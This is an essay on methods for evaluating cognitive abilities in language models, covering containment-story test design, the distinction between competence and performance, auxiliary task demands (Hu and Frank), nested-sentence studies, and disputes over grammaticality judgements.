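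Two further checks would help explain failures. First, in some stories Omar would carry the marble in his hand instead of in a container. If a model failed those too, its problem would not be specific to containment. Second, the evaluators would ask separately whether a marble stays in a bottomless mug when someone lifts it. A model that answered this correctly but still said the marble was in the garden would have the relevant fact but not use it. BrainBench's car questions lacked such a check.

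For the human comparison, 500 adults would each answer ten families, with the 40 stories in random order, so that every family had ten human answers. A separate group would test the stories first, so that the evaluators could remove confusing ones without raising the human score they later reported.

The evaluators would write down in advance what result refutes the claim. A reasonable rule is that the claim fails if the percentage of families the model solves is at least ten points below the human percentage on any of the five parts. With 100 families and a score near 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a gap of ten is unlikely to be chance.

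Suppose people solve 90% of the movement families. A model gets 99% of the basic stories right, 98% of those with the marble beside the mug, 97% of those that name the desk last and 60% of those with a bottomless mug. Its ordinary accuracy is 88.5%, but it can't have solved more than 60% of the families, so the claim fails. The errors suggest that the model often relies on the word "in". If they were spread evenly over the four versions, the claim could still fail, but they would suggest general unreliability instead.

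A model that passed all five parts would have a functional understanding of containment, at least in short English stories. Evaluators could learn more about its method by asking it, in a separate session, when an object moves with its container, and comparing its answer with its choices. A pass would not show that the model could load a van or guide a robot's hand, which would need separate tests.

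### Whether this is too slow for AI

One objection is that careful studies take too long. The infant dispute lasted 17 years. Developers release new models every few months, and Mitchell reports that people tell her negative results aren't worth publishing "since AI is improving so fast". The ConceptARC study tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but much stronger models have since replaced all three, so its percentages are weak evidence of what the best models do now.

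Mitchell answers that it is hard to do science when people use speculation about the future to reject studies of the present. This defends studying present models but doesn't make old results more up to date. A better reply is that findings about tests last longer than findings about models. Once Beger and colleagues had shown that a solver can produce correct grids from the numbers that stand for colours, anyone testing a later model on the same puzzles had to consider that possibility, and could change the numbers and run the test again.

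Much of the cost is also paid only once. If the 500 people in the containment study took 20 minutes each at $15 an hour, their pay would come to about $2,500. New stories from the same templates could reuse their results as the human baseline, perhaps with a small check that the new stories were no harder. Running another model on 2,000 short questions and scoring its answers automatically would take hours at most.

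Thinking of rival explanations and reading models' explanations by hand would both remain slow. Stronger models may use shortcuts that the controls weren't designed to catch, as happened with HellaSwag's distractors, and Beger and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to sort rules like those in their study. A full study of every ability for every new model is therefore unrealistic. Evaluators could reserve full studies for abilities that developers make strong claims about, and rerun the automatic parts for each release.

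Many users don't need a cognitive evaluation. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system for a particular job should test it on that job, whatever the system's cognitive profile.

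## When failure on a test does not show a missing ability

Most of the controls described so far catch a model that gets right answers without the intended ability. A model can also have the ability and still fail, because the test also requires something it can't do. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a given test. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of *swim*, whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

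### Infants and hidden toys

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. But Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that young infants may fail to search because they forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to uncover and grasp it.

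Later researchers removed the need to search by measuring how long infants looked at an event. In a 1985 study of five-month-olds, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman put a box behind a screen that swung up and back like a drawbridge, hiding the box as it rose. The screen then either stopped where the box would block it or kept going until it lay flat, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to be there still. (Infants can look longer for other reasons, such as a liking for movement, so these studies need controls too.)

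Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should take the same care with machines. A person and a machine may respond differently because of limits on how each takes in the question or gives an answer. Researchers should try to remove or equalise these limits before concluding that the machine lacks an ability.

His examples come from image recognition. One network made the seemingly bizarre mistake of confidently labelling a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle, but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance. This is weak evidence that the network sees as people do, but it removes much of the reason to think that it doesn't.

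A fair test may need different materials for people and machines. In one study, people's accuracy dropped sharply once a cropped piece of a photograph became slightly too small, while a network's accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit human vision. When they used pieces chosen to suit the network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

### What Hu and Frank measured in language models

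Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to text in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into word problems adds a demand for reading to an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder. Children often fail tests because of such demands, which affect younger children more. Hu and Frank predicted that these demands would also affect less capable language models more.

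They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions, on four abilities. Each test came in a more and a less demanding version:

| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
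| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes, narrowly (p = 0.046) |

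One pair in the grammar test was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding version, a model succeeded if it gave the first sentence the higher probability. In the other, it had to say which sentence was grammatical by answering "1" or "2", and the researchers tried the sentences in both orders. Models generally did better in the first version. Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above 50% in the second, so someone who used only that version could have concluded that they knew almost no grammar.

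The gap also shrank as OLMo 7B was trained, on both abilities that Hu and Frank tracked this way. The Pythia models were an exception to the pattern with size, as their gap stayed about the same from 1 to 12 billion parameters, perhaps because they were trained on much less text than the others.

Part of the result for written answers may have a simpler explanation. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds. If $p_1$ is a model's accuracy on the less demanding version and $p_2$ its accuracy on the more demanding one, the gap is

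$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A model with no relevant ability will be right about 50% of the time by guessing between two options, but it may be right only 1% of the time if it has to write the answer. The gap in log-odds is then 0 − (−4.6) = 4.6, even though the model has no hidden ability. The gap will shrink once larger models start writing correct answers. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in both versions, but it has the weakest statistical evidence of the three positive results.

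Hu and Frank did not test any commonsense benchmark. Their findings matter most for the small models that developers still compare on HellaSwag and PIQA, where a lettered list of options could hide an ability that log-likelihood scoring would reveal. The test format is much less likely to explain the errors of the strongest current models, which rarely have trouble understanding a short question.

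### Nested sentences, with and without practice

Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison between people and models. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are…", the model has to prefer *holds* to *hold* because the verb's subject is *the man*. The models made almost no errors on inner clauses this short. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…", they chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time. Random guessing would have done better, so the plural nouns on either side of *man* probably biased the models towards *hold*.

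In an earlier Italian experiment, people had stayed above chance on similar sentences. But those people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no preparation (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*). Andrew Lampinen therefore gave two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, a few example sentences before each test.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, summarises the results:

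| Model | With two example sentences | With eight |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | At least as good as people, and better on the more complex sentences | Significantly better than with two |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Better than people on almost all the nested structures | Significantly better than with two |

Even the two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received, so the original comparison gave no good reason to think that people have an ability to handle nested sentences that language models lack. It is hard to say how much of the change came from the examples, because both Chinchilla models were also several times larger than the largest GPT-2. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that preparation mattered, since the models stayed the same.

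### The case for identical tests

Some researchers criticize adapting a test to the machine. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. People did better than the models, which tended to answer yes whatever the sentence.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Two of the older models gave the grammatical version the higher probability nearly every time. The exception was sentences with clauses nested in the middle, on which people had also scored only 47.1%.

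Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. People judged one sentence at a time, while the models had the advantage of matched pairs. They argue that if probability reflects grammar, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without any pairing. The best cut-off they found classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

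Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that no probability cut-off should be expected to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because a sentence's probability also depends on how often people want to say what it says. Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and people write about "the moon" 10,000 times as often as about "the moons". Then the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will be ten times as probable as the correct "The moons emerge". These figures are invented, but GPT-2 did give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. Comparing "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge" removes the difference in subject matter.

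Their tests support this, though less strongly than the example suggests. In matched pairs, the grammatical sentence had the higher probability about 80% of the time. When grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were paired at random, the grammatical one had the higher probability at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length or word frequency.

The demand for identical tests is reasonable when the claim is that models judge sentences as people do. We can't directly measure the probabilities a person assigns to sentences, so comparing a model's probabilities can't support that claim, though it can support the claim that the model has learned a grammatical distinction. Lampinen's experiment is easier to defend against the demand for identical tests, because it gave the models a little of the preparation that people had already had.

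Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also ran the test with exactly the wording people had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, while the two older models stayed near chance. The older models' failure was therefore not evidence of a lasting limit on language models. The newer models may have seen the published sentences in training, which makes their advantage over people less certain.

### Two human-centred errors

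The first error, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. Their example is a WinoGrande question about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". Huginn, an experimental model, can repeat its internal calculations a variable number of times before it answers. It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, with more.

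One item is weak evidence, since the extra steps might have favoured "glow sticks" whatever the wording. A better test would include the twin sentence, in which something was too *small* and the answer should change to "jars". It is also debatable whether time to calculate is separate from the ability. People answer such questions almost at once, and a model that needs much longer may have the knowledge but lack the quick judgement that many people mean by common sense.

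The second error they describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from the human one. In their example, a model that adds by a general procedure is competent even if people add differently, whereas a model that has memorised a huge table of sums is not, because it would fail on sums outside the table.

A story about containers makes a similar test for common sense. Nina drops a ring into a mug in the kitchen, puts the mug in a basket and carries the basket to the garden. There she takes out the mug and empties it into a bucket. Most people would probably picture the scene. Suppose a model instead keeps a list of what directly holds each thing:

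| Event | Ring | Mug | Basket | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring dropped into mug | mug | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Mug put in basket | mug | basket | kitchen | garden |
| Basket carried to garden | mug | basket | garden | garden |
| Mug emptied into bucket | bucket | Nina's hand | garden | garden |

To find the ring before the last event, the model follows the list from ring to mug to basket to garden. Carrying the basket moves three things but changes only one entry. Few people would track objects this way, but the method handles any number of containers and any order of events. If the model also removed the ring from the list when someone lifted a mug with no bottom, it could pass the movement part of the containment test described earlier. Refusing to credit it because it had no mental picture would be mechanistic chauvinism.

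A method should be judged by how widely it works. An unfamiliar method is still a reason to test further, because it may fail where people wouldn't. If the mug also held paint, someone picturing the scene might realise that the ring was now covered in it, but the list has no place to record that.

### Keeping the excuse honest

A model's defenders can blame any failure on some demand of the test, and if every such excuse is accepted, no result can count against the ability. The dispute over letter puzzles with an altered alphabet shows how hard these excuses can be to judge. After Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse on these puzzles, the psychologists who ran the original study replied that the altered versions require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain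 the gap, since people can look back at the alphabet. But they raise this explanation after the result was known, and a critic could argue that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy.

To limit such excuses, whoever offers one should name the interfering demand and say why it isn't part of the ability. They should then remove it from the test without giving away the answer, and predict how much the score will improve before running the new version. For the letter puzzles, an evaluator could print each letter's position beside it. If counting was the obstacle, the models should then do nearly as well as they do on the ordinary alphabet.

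Hu and Frank came close to following this rule. They named the demands in advance and predicted that removing them would help smaller models most. The prediction could well have been wrong, and for one ability it was. One question testing that ability says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred such tempting answers even when they only had to compare two options, so having to write the answer can't fully explain their errors.

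The rule works the same way for a commonsense test. Suppose a small model scores 36% on three-option questions like those in Social IQA, where guessing gives 33%, and its developer says it has trouble with lettered lists. The developer predicts a score of at least 60% when evaluators compare the options' probabilities instead. Two more checks are needed. One asks which letter stands beside a given phrase, such as "mop up", which requires only letter matching. The other compares the options' probabilities without the question, in case the gain comes from artifacts. Four possible results, with invented scores, would lead to different conclusions:

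| Letter matching | Probabilities, with question | Probabilities, without question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 37% | The lettered list hid an ability to answer the questions |
| 99% | 65% | 37% | The model can match letters, so something else in the format lowered its score |
| 40% | 38% | 36% | Removing the demand did not help, so the excuse fails |
| 40% | 65% | 62% | Most of the gain comes from clues in the options |

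The first result would show only that the low score was poor evidence that the model lacks common sense. It would not make the model reliable for someone who has to use it with lettered lists.

When such predictions keep failing, a missing ability becomes the better explanation. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to speech. Researchers removed the need for speech by teaching American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone accepts that chimpanzees might one day succeed on an even more accommodating test, but thinks the result makes it safer to conclude that they lack the ability.

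He reaches a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that had to label two simple shapes as the same or different. The task required only two labels, and blurred vision could not explain the failures. On one of these problems, people learned the rule from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples.
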